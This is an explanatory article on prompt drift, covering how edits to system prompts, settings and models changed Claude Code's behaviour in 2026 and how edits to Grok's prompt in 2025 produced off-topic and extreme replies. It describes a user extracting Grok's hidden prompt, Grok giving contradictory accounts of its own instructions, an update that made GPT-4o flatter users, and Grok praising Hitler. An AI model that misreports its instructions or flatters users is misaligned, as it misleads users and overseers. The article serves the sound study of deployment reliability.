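# Prompt drift: how changes to instructions alter the behaviour of deployed AI models

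## What prompt drift is and who changes a deployed model's instructions

Prompt drift is the gradual change in a deployed AI system's written instructions as the people who run it edit them. Most such systems are built on a large language model, a program that continues text. A company that wants an assistant for its customers usually rents a model from a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and adapts it with instructions in ordinary language, covering which products exist, what tone to take and when to hand a customer over to a person. The standing instructions that a developer places before every user's message are called the system prompt.

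Editing a system prompt can improve a deployed model in minutes, without retraining. But a sentence that someone adds to address one complaint stays in the prompt for every later conversation, including those unrelated to the complaint.

### How a model's input comes together

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the model receives a much longer text that software assembles for each request. Besides the system prompt and the user's message, this text may include earlier turns of the conversation, documents retrieved by a search system, and descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database lookup.

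Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools* shows the template that the company's interface fills in when a developer supplies tools. The template starts with a sentence introducing the tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration. The developer's system prompt therefore sits in the middle of text that other people wrote. A colleague who rewrites one tool's description changes the model's input without opening the system prompt.

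Instruction layers are the separately written texts that software joins in this way, such as a system prompt, a tool description or a user's request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds several more, which the company describes in *How Claude remembers your project*.

| Layer | Who writes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed policy | IT or operations staff | Every session on the organisation's machines |
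| User instructions | An individual developer | All of that developer's projects |
| Project instructions | The team, through its shared code repository | Everyone working on the project |
| Local instructions | An individual developer | That developer's copy of one project |
| Automatic memory | The model, from corrections and preferences | One project on one machine |

Claude Code combines the instruction files in order from the broadest to the most specific, and later files do not replace earlier ones. Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". In a large repository that several teams share, the program can also load another team's instructions unless a developer excludes them. Two engineers on the same project, using the same version of the product, may give the model different inputs because one of them keeps a personal file or because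 the model's saved notes stay on a single machine.

From the joined text the model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. If x stands for the whole input and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the first tokens of the answer, then

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

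The input x appears in every factor. An editor who adds a rule about refunds also changes x for questions about delivery, so any of the probabilities may change, though often by too little to alter the answer.

Changing a prompt sometimes changes a model's performance a lot. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested prompt additions on two small models and found that stricter instructions about output format made both better at extracting structured data. But when Commey added general-purpose rules to the end of the user prompt, one model's score on answering from retrieved documents with proper citations fell from 26 of 30 cases to 9. The test shows that an addition that looks sensible can make a model worse at some tasks, but it is too small to show how often this happens. Researchers also disagree about prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes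 when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

### Two meanings of the term

Companies that sell software for managing and monitoring prompts define prompt drift differently. Arize's *What Is Prompt Drift?* uses the term only for changes to a prompt's text. By its definition, a prompt drifts when several people make dozens of small edits over months, each reasonable by itself. The edited prompt may contain a request for concise answers near the top and one for detailed explanations near the bottom, and it may still mention tools that the team removed long ago. Copies of a prompt can also drift. For example, a team duplicates a prompt for a second use, the two versions receive different fixes, and six months later there are five variants, only one of which contains an important improvement.

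PromptLayer's *Prompt drift* uses the same term for a decline in output quality as the system around a prompt changes, even if the prompt itself does not. In its example, which would not be prompt drift under Arize's definition, a support team uses one prompt to summarise customer tickets. After some months, the summaries become longer and less structured and sometimes miss the main issue, although the prompt is essentially the same.

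The few research papers that use the term tend to apply it to changes in the prompt's text. Commey describes prompt drift as arising while developers refine a prompt, with unintended effects on behaviour they were not working on. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper hosted by the machine-learning conference ICLR, also deals with edits to prompt templates. It notes that teams often treat these edits as "non-functional", meaning tidying that should not change behaviour.

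"Prompt drift" is best used to mean the accumulated change in a deployed prompt's text through successive edits, along with the divergence between copies of it. This usage is more practical because people can check for a change in the text by comparing two versions, whereas a decline in quality still has to be traced to a cause. PromptLayer describes behaviour drift, a change over time in a deployed system's outputs, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other, since a team may rewrite half a prompt and see no difference in the answers, or see the answers change when nobody has edited the prompt.

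Model drift is an older term from machine learning before chatbots. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines it as a loss of performance when real-world data moves away from the model's training data, and gives the example of a fraud detector from before the pandemic that no longer fits how people shop. Arize extends the term to cover a provider's update of the model.

The vendors' glossaries are good evidence of how practitioners talk, but they provide no evidence of how common prompt drift is, since they give no counts and the vendors sell products to fix it.

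### Four reasons why an output changes

The most obvious cause of prompt drift is an edit to the prompt. For example, a customer reports that a shop's assistant recommended a product the shop cannot supply, and someone adds a sentence forbidding such recommendations. The assistant may then also stop mentioning products that will be back in stock next week, which nobody intended.

Changing the model can have a similar effect even when the prompt stays the same. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at greater length than its predecessor, so the same request for a summary may produce a longer one after an upgrade. The company that runs the application does not always choose when the model changes. Commey points out that providers update their models frequently, sometimes without renaming them.

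Changes to settings or inputs can also alter a model's behaviour. Settings are the numbers and options that software sends along with the text. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent. Arize's *What Is Data Drift (For LLMs)?* describes a retrieval system in which somebody rewrites a policy page, so the model reads different text even though the prompt template is unchanged. The line between an input change and a prompt edit is partly a convention, because the retrieved page and the template end up in the same text. Arize suggests counting edits to the instructions as prompt drift and shifts in inserted material as input changes, and recording versions of both.

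Finally, an output may differ even when the company can find no cause in its own records. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer. In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and each answer then built on the words before it.

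This happens because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because computers round at each step, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant code with versions that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Ordinary services rarely offer this, so deployed prompts have a noise floor, the amount by which outputs differ when the same prompt is run again with nothing changed. A single odd answer after an edit therefore does not prove that the edit caused it.

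These causes often occur together. PromptLayer's support team had moved to a newer model, added a tool that inserts customer data, and begun to receive tickets about another product line before anyone noticed that its summaries had got worse. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses this problem in software that must pass formal validation, such as a clinical research platform. A new model version, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can each change what the system does with no visible change in the application's code, so the product in use may no longer behave like the version that passed its tests.

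### Who edits prompts, and why an edit may leave no trace

Because prompts are prose, the people who shape them are often not programmers. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, only four of whom were software engineers. The rest were researchers, designers, data scientists and marketing staff. One designer, working on a creative-writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, judged whether each sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a very large spreadsheet. Participants also described lawyers who checked outputs for legal accuracy and specialists who probed for failures, and some participants adjusted their prompts in response to feedback. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the proportions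 are not a reliable guide to the industry as a whole.

Subject experts sometimes write the rules. For *PolicyPad* (2025), a study of software for drafting model policies, researchers recruited 22 domain experts, ten of them in mental health, and had small groups write policy statements and test them on a model. Companies can also put legal and security requirements in the organisation-wide instruction file, which Anthropic recommends for reminders about compliance and data handling.

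In an example from Arize, an engineer changes the template in the code repository, a product manager adjusts the tone in a web console, and a support lead adds a clause during an incident. No single comparison of old and new text shows the combined result of their edits.

Whether a team can later reconstruct a prompt change depends on where someone made it. Program code is normally kept under version control, a system that stores every version of a file with its author and date. When an engineer proposes a change, a colleague reviews the altered lines before approving them. A prompt in a console text box or a database row may bypass all of this. Saving an edit overwrites the old text, which is lost unless someone has built in a history, and the application uses the new text from the next request. The logs of the model's answers may not identify which prompt produced each one, so if complaints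 rise three weeks later, the team may suspect an edit but be unable to tell what changed.

Shared documents have the same weakness. Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026) write in *LLARS* that subject experts and developers typically work apart and revise prompts in shared documents without version control. They give this as the reason for building their own software, but they did not measure it. Their software shows that web-based editing can include version control. It lets counsellors and programmers write a prompt together in a browser and keeps a separate history for each block of text, so users can compare versions and restore an earlier one.

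### The vocabulary of testing

A team can see from a record of edits what changed, but not which change caused the harm. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 struggled to turn evaluation results into improvements, in part because a low score does not show whether the prompt, the temperature or the retrieval system is at fault.

Engineers describe the problem in terms from software testing and machine learning. A regression is something the system did correctly before a change and no longer does. To catch regressions, a team reruns a fixed set of test inputs and checks, called a regression suite, after every change. Anthropic advises in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a system should pass nearly all of such a suite, because it could already handle those cases. A falling score therefore means that something has broken.

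In ablation, the tester removes one part of the prompt at a time and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this line by line with Claude Code's system prompt while investigating complaints in 2026. Ablation also helps teams prune prompts, because they tend to keep old clauses when nobody remembers what they were for.

Both methods need a way to decide whether an answer is good. A program can check whether an output contains the right date or follows a required format, but not whether a reply to an angry customer has the right tone. For that, many teams use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Judges are quicker and cheaper than human graders, but their grades vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human judgement. A judge also has its own prompt, and editing that prompt can change the scores even when the answers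 stay the same.

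## Claude Code, March to July 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse at programming. In a postmortem published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API.

Only one of the changes was an edit to the system prompt. The others were a new default setting and a programming error that removed text from the model's input.

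| Change | Dates in the postmortem | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic restored the higher default |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Corrected in version 2.1.101 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Removed in version 2.1.116 |

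### What each change did

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and subscribers' usage allowances lasted longer. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box. When users complained, the company made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic changed the default back to high on 7 April.

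Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a return to high effort on 7 April for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who connect with an API key or through a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did not get high effort back until the week of 20 April, according to Anthropic's weekly summary of releases.

The caching bug affected the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this record in the conversation, so the input on each later turn includes the reasons for earlier edits. Prompt caching saves money by storing a processed copy of recent input, which the provider deletes after a period of inactivity. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the stored copy would be gone, and the provider would have to process the whole conversation again. The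 change was supposed to make this cheaper by removing the old reasoning once.

Instead, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. The model kept editing files with no record of why it had started, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The shortened requests also no longer matched the stored copies, and Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

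Comparing prompt versions would not have revealed the bug, because nobody had edited an instruction. It had gone undetected through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Heavy users often leave sessions idle, though. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, counted 11 such sessions on one computer the day after the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in recent ones.

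The length limit came with a new model, Opus 4.7, whose wordiness helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before the model's release and tried to shorten the model's output through training, product design and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt instructed the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April and removed it four days later, after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. People using the two older models also received the line.

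### Why three faults looked like one decline

The faults a user encountered depended on their subscription, their model and how they worked. A Max subscriber who stayed on Opus 4.6 and never changed the effort setting had medium effort from 4 March until the week of 20 April. A Team subscriber got high effort back on 7 April, but one who often left sessions open over lunch was still affected by the caching bug until 10 April. That user then had six days without any of the three faults before the length limit took effect. Someone who worked in short, fresh sessions would never have encountered the caching bug.

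All of these people would have reported on a public forum that Claude had got worse, but at different times and with different symptoms. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Averages make this kind of fault hard to see. If a bug affects one session in ten and lowers the success rate in those sessions by 10 percentage points, the overall success rate falls by one point.

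VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) lists several other changes from the same weeks, including a February switch to what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking and an adjustment in early March to how long the company stores cached input. On 26 March, the day the caching bug shipped, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at peak hours, and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. A subscriber whose allowance suddenly ran out that week could have been affected by either the bug or the peak-hours change, but Anthropic had announced only the latter. The length limit arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed a difference on 17 April would naturally have attributed it to the model.

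The release notes did not help customers tell these changes apart. The 4 March notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, list medium effort as the new default on Opus 4.6 for Max and Team subscribers. But the changelog entries for 10 and 16 April mention neither the caching fix nor the length limit, and the 20 April notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*, do not mention the limit's removal.

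Outsiders therefore had to work from behaviour alone, and their evidence varied in quality. The most detailed complaint that VentureBeat describes came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that since February the model had reasoned less, stopped early more often and shifted from reading code first to editing it first. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that a February change had hidden the reasoning from the interface but had not reduced it. That could explain the lower estimates of reasoning depth, but it does not obviously explain why the model used its tools differently.

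A widely shared benchmark result was weaker evidence of a decline. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the score had dropped by only about two points on the tasks common to both runs.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also suggested that people might have got used to the model and begun to notice its flaws. The postmortem showed that changes to the software had caused many of the problems users complained about. It does not explain the February start that Laurenzo reported, because the earliest of the three changes it describes dates from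 4 March.

### How the length limit passed weeks of testing

Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. Evaluations, which are scored test tasks, can reveal only losses in the abilities they test. OpenAI had the same problem a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o passed its tests but turned out to flatter users. Anthropic has not named the evaluations it ran before release or the one that later exposed the problem.

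The staff who tried out the line may also have been using a different prompt from the one customers got. In late March or early April, Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses the leaked code to list nearly 30 components that the program can add to the system prompt, many of them only under certain conditions. In that version, only Anthropic employees' copies of the prompt included the length limit. Customers' copies contained a request for short, concise responses and another to be "extra concise". Employees' copies replaced the second request with a reminder that the model was writing for a person who could not see most of its tool calls.

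If those differences still existed on 16 April, employees had tested the word limit alongside a passage encouraging fuller explanation, while customers received it alongside two other instructions to be brief. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it would fit the company's statement that the limit was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, and its later decision to have more employees use the exact public version.

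It is less clear why a word limit would make code worse, and Anthropic has not published an explanation. A model's own words become part of its input, so the sentences it writes between tool calls can serve as working notes, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for them. However, the model also reasons in separate blocks, which the instruction did not mention.

Part of the effect on Opus 4.7 may have come from its more literal reading of instructions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, warned that prompts written for earlier models might give unexpected results because the new model takes instructions literally where its predecessors read them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic's user guide, *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, gives "be brief" as an example of an instruction the model may now follow more precisely. But literal reading cannot be the whole explanation, because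 Opus 4.6 lost as much as Opus 4.7 when Anthropic finally measured the effect.

That measurement came from the line-by-line ablation, which Anthropic scored on a broader set of evaluations than it had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

### What the 3% figure leaves open

The postmortem gives the drop as 3% without specifying whether it is relative or absolute. If the model had been solving 60% of the tasks, a relative drop would leave it at 58.2% and an absolute drop at 57%. Anthropic did not publish the starting score, the number of tasks or the number of runs, and a drop this small is hard to distinguish from chance without a large test.

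Only one evaluation showed the drop, and the more comparisons a team makes, the more drops it will find by chance. Removing 20 lines in turn and scoring each version on ten evaluations makes 200 comparisons. Even if none of the lines had any effect, about ten results would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models' scores fell by the same amount. Even if the drop was due to chance, removing the line was a low-risk precaution, since the worst outcome was somewhat longer answers.

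The size of the effect also depends on what else is in the prompt. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change little, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither matters. To separate the effect of the length limit from that of the other edits, Anthropic would have needed scores for four prompts: one with only the limit, one with only the other edits, one with both and one with neither. It has not published such a comparison.

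Testing every combination of blocks in a long system prompt is impractical. *Arbiter*, a study of coding assistants' prompts, divides a February 2026 version of Claude Code's system prompt into 56 blocks. *Imperative Interference* (2026) uses the same division and classifies only 22 blocks as removable, because removing any of the other 34 would break the model's tools or its security policy. Removing each of the 22 blocks in turn takes 22 comparisons with the full prompt, and removing every pair takes 231 more. Testing every combination would take over four million.

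The length limit was in force for only four days, so it cannot account for the complaints of March and early April. It was nonetheless the fault that most directly exposed how Anthropic tested its prompts, and most of the controls that the company announced on 23 April concern prompt changes:

- Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
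- It will continue the line-by-line ablation.
- It has built software that makes prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Its instructions for the Claude Code project now require that a change meant for one model apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will go through a wider set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release.
- More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
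- The company will improve its automated code reviewer and let it see more of the related code.

The last measure is based on an experiment on the caching bug. Anthropic ran its reviewer again on the code changes that had caused the bug, this time giving it all the relevant repositories. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Requiring separate tests for each model addresses a weakness, since the length limit had applied to two models whose wordiness was not the problem. A gradual release lets a company compare customers who have a prompt edit with those who don't over the same days, so a new model or a change to usage limits is less likely to distort the result.

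By July the team had also made one person responsible for the system prompt. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that this person must approve every change. Wu told Willison that they could not be completely confident an edit had improved the product, but that they did a lot to avoid making it worse. The team mainly measures whether Claude can complete a well-defined task, and has been adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as saying it is time to go to sleep or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

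### Conflicting instructions in a single request

Some of the prompt's problems predated the length limit. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) searched the 56 blocks of the February prompt for instructions that interfered with each other, and labelled 21 cases. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a task-list tool. A general section required the model to use it always and very frequently, while the instructions for saving code changes and submitting them for review prohibited it.

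Another 13 cases were overlaps. The rule that the model must read a file before editing it appeared in three places, each worded slightly differently. The three versions agreed at the time, but someone who later changed one could easily have missed the other two. Mason infers from the text that separate teams wrote these parts or that people added them at different times. Mason was the only person to label the cases. The contradictions are real, but Mason studied the prompt without running it, so nobody knows how often they changed what the model did.

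Anthropic later found conflicting instructions in actual use. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Shihipar describes reading transcripts of employees' sessions. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the user's instructions and the skills conflicted. Skills are files of instructions that the model loads when a task calls for them.

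According to Shihipar, Claude can usually work out what the user wants, but it must first reason more carefully about the conflicting messages. Researchers have measured how much conflicting instructions reduce performance in controlled experiments. Anthropic gave no figures for how often conflicts occurred in Claude Code or how much they lowered the quality of the work.

### The July reduction

In the same article, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Shihipar told Willison that the cut also applied to the slightly older Opus 4.8. Earlier models kept the full prompt.

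Anthropic moved its guidance on code review and verification into skills. Where instructions about tools had appeared twice, it kept only the copy in the tools' own descriptions, and it had the model look up some of those descriptions only when needed. The instructions that a model reads during a long task may therefore have shrunk by much less than 80%.

The old prompt had a strict rule on code comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers. The model was to "default to writing no comments" and never to write a comment longer than one short line. In Breunig's list from April, the first part of this rule appears only in the employees' copy, so it may have reached customers by the same route as the length limit. The rule was sometimes wrong, because some users want thorough documentation and complicated code may need a paragraph of explanation. Anthropic had accepted this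 because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule.

The new prompt instructs the model to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". This gives much the same result as the old rule in a project with hardly any comments, but the opposite result in a heavily documented one, which is probably what the people working there want. The new wording is also less likely to clash with a team's own instructions, since the team's existing code usually reflects its preferences. A user who wants full documentation in a project that has none would still have to ask for it.

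However, the new rule is harder to test. A simple program can check whether any comment is longer than one line, but a tester has to compare comments with other files to check whether they match the surrounding code, and may need a person or a model judge to decide what counts as a match.

Wu described a similar revision to a rule that told the model always to verify changes to a product's interface, which is excessive when a user wants a quick correction to one piece of text. The team limited the rule to larger changes and added an explanation of why running the application matters. Wu was still not satisfied, because the new version does not define a large change. Wu's general point was that a statement that is right 90% of the time is still in the prompt for the other 10%, so its author should think about those cases.

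The July result of "no measurable loss" should be treated with caution, because tests of the length limit had also shown no regression at first. Anthropic had broadened its testing since then, so the July result is better evidence, but it covers only what the coding evaluations measure. It also applies only to the removed text as a whole. Some deleted lines may have been useful and others harmful, with the effects cancelling out.

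OpenAI had a similar experience. In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, the company reported that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%.

### Why a prompt for one model can hamper the next

Many lines in a system prompt exist because an earlier model did something wrong. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares such lines to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did the thing they prohibit. When a new model no longer has the fault, the line stops preventing errors but still applies in the cases where it was always wrong. For example, the ban on long comments prevented many bad comments and a few good ones with older models, but with a model that comments sensibly, it mostly prevents good ones.

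Anthropic used to include examples to show models how to use each tool, but Shihipar found that newer models stuck too closely to the examples and did better without them. Repeating instructions also helped earlier models, which sometimes missed an instruction the first time or gave more weight to the end of a long input. If a model follows an instruction after one reading, extra copies mainly add the risk that their wording will diverge.

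Model makers have been removing such instructions for some time. When Anthropic moved Claude Code to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the system prompt shrank only from 188 to 169 lines, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anthropic removed some quick fixes for problems that the new model apparently no longer had. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that prompts were short for the earliest models, grew as models became able to follow more instructions, and are now shrinking again.

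Keeping a separate prompt for each model avoids imposing one model's corrections on another, but it leaves more copies to maintain. A team that fixes a security instruction in the short prompt must also make the fix in the long one, or the two will differ. Customers have the same problem with their own instructions, which Anthropic does not rewrite when it releases a model. Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that helps users trim their project files and skills.

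Newer models do not always need fewer instructions. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compared successive prompts for Anthropic's general chat product. The Fable 5.1 prompt relaxed a rule against bullet points and shortened the guidance on web searches, but considerably expanded the definition of sensitive financial information. It also told the model to avoid the word "honestly". Breunig found that this instruction had disappeared and then returned across the Opus prompts from version 4.6 to version 5, presumably because the habit had reappeared in a later model.

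## Grok in 2025: edits to a public chatbot's prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, makes its mistakes in public, whereas Claude Code's faults reached its users in private sessions. Since December 2024 Grok has been part of Musk's social network X, where anyone can type "@grok" in a post and get an answer in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of how people use the bot to make sexualised images of others, cites an analysis of 41,000 public exchanges in which users mostly wanted information, fact-checks or help in a debate.

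Three times in 2025, xAI blamed bad replies on text that had got into Grok's prompt.

| Date | What changed, according to xAI | Who or what xAI blamed | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new line told Grok to ignore certain sources about Musk and Donald Trump | A recent recruit who had not asked for confirmation | Unknown |
| 14 May | A new line told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic | An unauthorised edit that bypassed review | Several hours |
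| 7–8 July | A code update added a set of old instructions | The update | 16 hours |

### February: an instruction about sources

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of replies in which it wrote that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. As a quick fix, xAI added a prompt line that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Grok had also been naming Musk as the biggest source of misinformation.

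A user then asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, and told it to print all the instructions it followed to answer. eWeek reported that one instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A post of 23 February, reproduced by Latin Times, showed the line in the part of the prompt about search results. Grok could still find pages making that claim, but it was supposed to disregard them. Few other questions would turn up such pages, so the line probably had little effect on Grok's other answers.

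Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. In posts quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. xAI did not say when the employee had added the line.

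It is unclear whether anyone had reviewed the edit. The Decoder reported that reviewers had missed it before a larger update went out. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, had asked on X whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. xAI needed more careful reviews if a reviewer had overlooked the line, or compulsory review if nobody had to look at it.

Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. Users had caught the problem. However, the prompt also instructed Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. xAI did not publish the prompt at that time, so outsiders had to extract it from the model.

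### 14 May: one topic under unrelated posts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes one user who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another who asked about a wrestling match. A baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics also got such a reply, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

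*New York Times* reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The problem lasted several hours. By Thursday the replies had disappeared from X, and that night, nearly two days after the edit, xAI published an explanation, as Cheddar reported. The company had restored the previous prompt.

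The off-topic replies are well documented, but the explanation for them comes only from xAI. The company wrote that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. It did not publish the wording of the edit, name the person who made it or say what had happened to them. VentureBeat noted that the edit could have been a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or an experiment that went wrong.

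Grok's own answers were unreliable evidence of what the missing text said. In some replies it said it had been instructed to treat the "genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it said no. A supposed copy of the temporary prompt also circulated, but Grok had generated it, and a model can produce convincing instructions that never existed. The copy told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". If the copy was accurate, that instruction might explain why Grok cast doubt on 15 May on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder considers that reply a possible side effect of the edit. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about both the "genocide" and the Holocaust.

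### Why an instruction surfaces in unrelated conversations

The system prompt is part of every request, so the model receives a line about South Africa even when the user asks about baseball. People who write such a line usually mean it to apply only when the subject comes up, but the model receives only the text. The instruction "If a user asks about farm attacks, mention both sides" states that condition, so it doesn't apply to a question about baseball. A model trained to follow its system prompt may try to obey "Make clear that the attacks are real" in any reply, because that instruction has no condition.

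Short posts probably make this worse. Many people ask Grok little more than "is this true?", which gives the model almost no information about the subject. A detailed political instruction may then be the most specific text in the input. The May instruction probably had no condition limiting when it applied, but xAI has not released the wording.

Even a small rate of such errors is conspicuous on a public network. If a bot writes 100,000 replies in a day and an instruction intrudes on 1% of them, it publishes 1,000 strange posts. Yet an employee who tried the new prompt on 20 unrelated questions would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

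The same mechanism can explain why Grok apologised for going off topic and then did it again. When a user objected, the software sent the same faulty prompt along with a thread that now contained Grok's remarks about South Africa. Those remarks made the subject look relevant.

The February instruction was narrower. It affected answers only when a search returned pages that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, so someone had to ask about that subject to notice its effect.

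### July: retired instructions return

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. By 6 July Grok's published prompt contained two new lines, which instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new instructions on the morning of 8 July.

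That day Grok's replies became far more extreme. It posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Some of these replies were unprovoked, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

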